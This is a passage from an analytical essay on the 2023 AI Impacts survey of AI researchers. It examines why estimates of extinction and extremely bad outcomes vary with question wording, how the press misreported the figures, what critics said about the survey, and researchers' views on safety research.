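A better explanation is that people differ in what they count as extremely bad. Someone might expect machines to permanently make every important decision in place of humans, but to look after people well. That is permanent disempowerment, but they could reasonably count it as "on balance bad" or even "on balance good". The mean for "on balance bad" was 18%, and seven of those percentage points would be enough to close the gap. Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that it isn't clear which catastrophes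 respondents have in mind, and that some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

The number of categories may also matter. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probabilities lean towards equal shares for whatever categories the questioner offers, an effect called partition dependence. They suspect that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. An equal share is 20% with five categories, but 50% for an extinction question, which has two possible outcomes. People are therefore likely to give an unlikely event a higher probability when it has its own question.

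In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities, success or failure, and 23% when it suggested a comparison with all the other applicants. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated this and related experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the probability judgements and no consistent effect on choices between bets. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) explains the pull towards even answers differently. In its formal model, people want to report something close to what they believe but also prefer to stay noncommittal, so they spread their answers more evenly.

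A rough calculation shows how strong the pull would have to be in ESPAI. Suppose the average answer is a mixture of what people believe and the equal share, where *w* is the weight on the equal share:

answer = (1 − *w*) × belief + *w* × equal share

The equal share is 20% for "extremely bad" and 50% for the general extinction question, a difference of 30 points. The answers differ by 7.2 points, so 7.2 = 30*w*, which makes *w* 0.24 and the underlying belief about 5.5%. A pull of about a quarter of the way toward the equal share would explain the entire gap, if both questions describe the same event. But the pull can't be equally strong for everyone, because then nobody would have answered the extinction question with less than 12%, and more than half answered with less than 10%.

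The 2022 results are a bigger problem for this explanation. That year's survey used the same five categories and the same general extinction question, but the mean for "extremely bad" was 14% and the mean for extinction was 15.7%, less than two points apart. In 2023 the first mean was five points lower and the second was half a point higher, so only the outcome question shows a fall in researchers' fear of catastrophe. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, so its mean could easily be off by two points, but a five-point fall would probably still have shown up. Partition dependence may account for some of the 2023 gap, but most of it seems to come from something else that changed that year, possibly the order of the questions, which AI Impacts revised.

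The answers to the extinction questions are also inconsistent with each other. Extinction from losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But its mean estimate was three percentage points higher, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Mowshowitz suggests this may be the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The wording may also have reminded people of a danger they hadn't been thinking about.

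Other ways of asking have produced much lower numbers. Grace and colleagues cite Karger and colleagues (2023), who found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of very unlikely events. In the same project, AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 3%, and forecasters with excellent track records gave it 0.38%. Grace doubts that ESPAI's respondents meant such tiny numbers, because someone who thinks the probability is 0.0001% and rounds to a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%.

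### No matching question about good outcomes

The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire has no counterpart to its extinction questions for good outcomes, such as a question about the probability that AI advances cause rapid growth in human flourishing, and AI Impacts lists none among its 2023 results. On the closest question, the median respondent in 2023 gave an 80% chance that technological improvement would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within thirty years of HLMI. But someone can expect that speedup and still fear its effects.

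Researchers therefore estimated the chance of good outcomes only as shares of 100%, assuming that HLMI exists. These estimates are best compared with the other categories of the same question, where the mean was 23% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely bad". The control question produced a figure more than twice as high as that 9%, at 19.4%, so comparing it with the 23% would misleadingly suggest that researchers consider the best and worst outcomes almost equally likely.

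A stand-alone question might also produce a higher figure for good outcomes. If the pull towards equal shares were as strong as in the calculation above, a yes-or-no question would raise the mean for "extremely good" from 23% to about 30%. It would raise the mean for good outcomes as a whole, currently 52%, by only about two points, because they already take up two of the five categories. These numbers are illustrations, since partition dependence probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but they show why it is unfair to compare a good-outcome figure from one kind of question with an extinction-risk figure from another.

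### Hope and fear in the same people

In the 2023 survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Among net optimists, who made up 68% of respondents, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least the same chance.

By these percentages, net optimists made up about 57% of the respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That group was 58% of all respondents, and the net optimists in it were about 33% of all respondents.

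Respondents who had studied in Asia show the same mixture. Their medians were higher than those of other regions for both good categories and also for the extinction questions, where their median was 10%, compared with 5% for people who had studied in North America or Europe.

About 35% of all respondents, or just over half of net optimists, gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance. AI Impacts therefore went a little too far when it wrote in its summary of the results that there are "few confident optimists or pessimists" about advanced AI. The 64% figure also includes people who entered only 1% at each end, and a form with five boxes may encourage people to put something in each one.

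### What the press reported

Most coverage in early January 2024 led with extinction. FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) reported that almost 58% of respondents saw a 5% chance of "human extinction and other AI related outcomes". The 58% are the respondents who, on the outcome question, gave a chance of 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome, of which extinction was only an example. IT Brew (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate", although the means were between 9% and 19%.

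Some outlets reported the optimistic figures but misdescribed the results. The Independent's *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say* mentioned the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. It also said that 48% of participants saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes, but that was the share among net optimists only. VentureBeat gave both the 68% and the 58% and described respondents as "close to evenly split on positive and negative impacts", but a third of respondents belong to both groups, so the percentages don't show a split. IFLScience described the results better by quoting the researchers' conclusion that most people put some weight on both extremes.

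The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* repeated Grace's remark to New Scientist that the general belief in a risk that isn't tiny is more telling than the exact percentage. That is a sensible way to read the extinction figures, given how much they depend on wording, and it would apply equally well to the figures for extremely good outcomes.

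Journalists also continue to collect individuals' estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed figures from 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It noted that people use the term for anything from extinction to a loss of control over society. These figures come from a few well-known people, and there is no equally familiar term for the probability of a good outcome.

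### Does the survey invite alarm?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some of them require respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he argued that almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would properly assess each risk and benefit.

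Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this, though not to the exclusion of everything else. In the FAQ, Grace adds that half of respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

Dietterich is right that the questionnaire as a whole is unbalanced. It has three questions about extinction and a list of eleven worrying scenarios, but no list of possible benefits. Grace's point about everyday risks doesn't resolve this, since reading about eleven dangers could make people gloomier before they reach the outcome question. But the outcome question itself is balanced, with two good categories, two bad ones and an example at each end. The assumption of HLMI doesn't seem to produce the alarming figures, since the extinction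 questions don't include it and their means are higher.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that it raises extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is true of the general question, though the control question specifies a cause. The same objection applies to the hopeful answers, because respondents didn't have to explain how HLMI would make humanity flourish.

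### Two conclusions that don't follow

Most researchers lean towards good outcomes, but that alone doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. People who lean towards good outcomes don't necessarily consider catastrophe negligible, and nearly half of net optimists gave catastrophe a 5% or higher chance. The organisers also never asked whether the likely benefits justify the risk. That judgement depends on the alternatives, and the outcome question doesn't include any. For example, a patient might accept a 9% chance of dying in an operation that can't wait, but refuse the same odds if surgeons could make it much safer in a few years.

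The median researcher gave extinction a 5% chance on two of the three extinction questions, if "extinction" includes permanent disempowerment. This doesn't show that researchers are pessimists, because someone who gives extinction 5% could also give good outcomes 80%, and 68% of respondents were net optimists. A 5% chance of extinction would be an enormous danger by the standards of aviation or medicine, and people can reasonably demand action because of it. That argument is about how much risk to tolerate, and someone who expects things to go well can accept it.

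### What respondents wanted done

The organisers also asked 675 respondents in 2023 which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The answers leaned very slightly towards faster progress:

| Preferred speed | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

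In total, 38% preferred faster progress and 35% slower progress, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mowshowitz suggests that even people who fear HLMI have little reason to want a slowdown in the next five years if they expect HLMI to be decades away. Comparing each respondent's preferred speed with their forecast of when HLMI will arrive would test this.

Respondents agreed much more about safety research, which the organisers defined as research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Of the 1,329 people who answered, 36% wanted society to prioritise it more, 34% much more, and 8% less or much less. The question didn't mention any cost, and researchers may be inclined to favour more research.

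Other answers showed less concern. When respondents considered Stuart Russell's argument about overly literal systems, 31% thought working on this problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, but 30% thought it was less valuable. Of those asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were almost entirely or to a large extent due to misunderstandings of AI research.

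Even so, many of the optimists must have wanted more safety research. The organisers assigned questions at random, so the shares should hold approximately for all respondents. If 68% were net optimists and 70% wanted safety research to have more priority, at least 38% fit both descriptions, which is more than half of the net optimists. Similarly, 65% preferred progress at the current speed or faster, so at least 35% wanted more priority for safety research without wanting AI to slow down.
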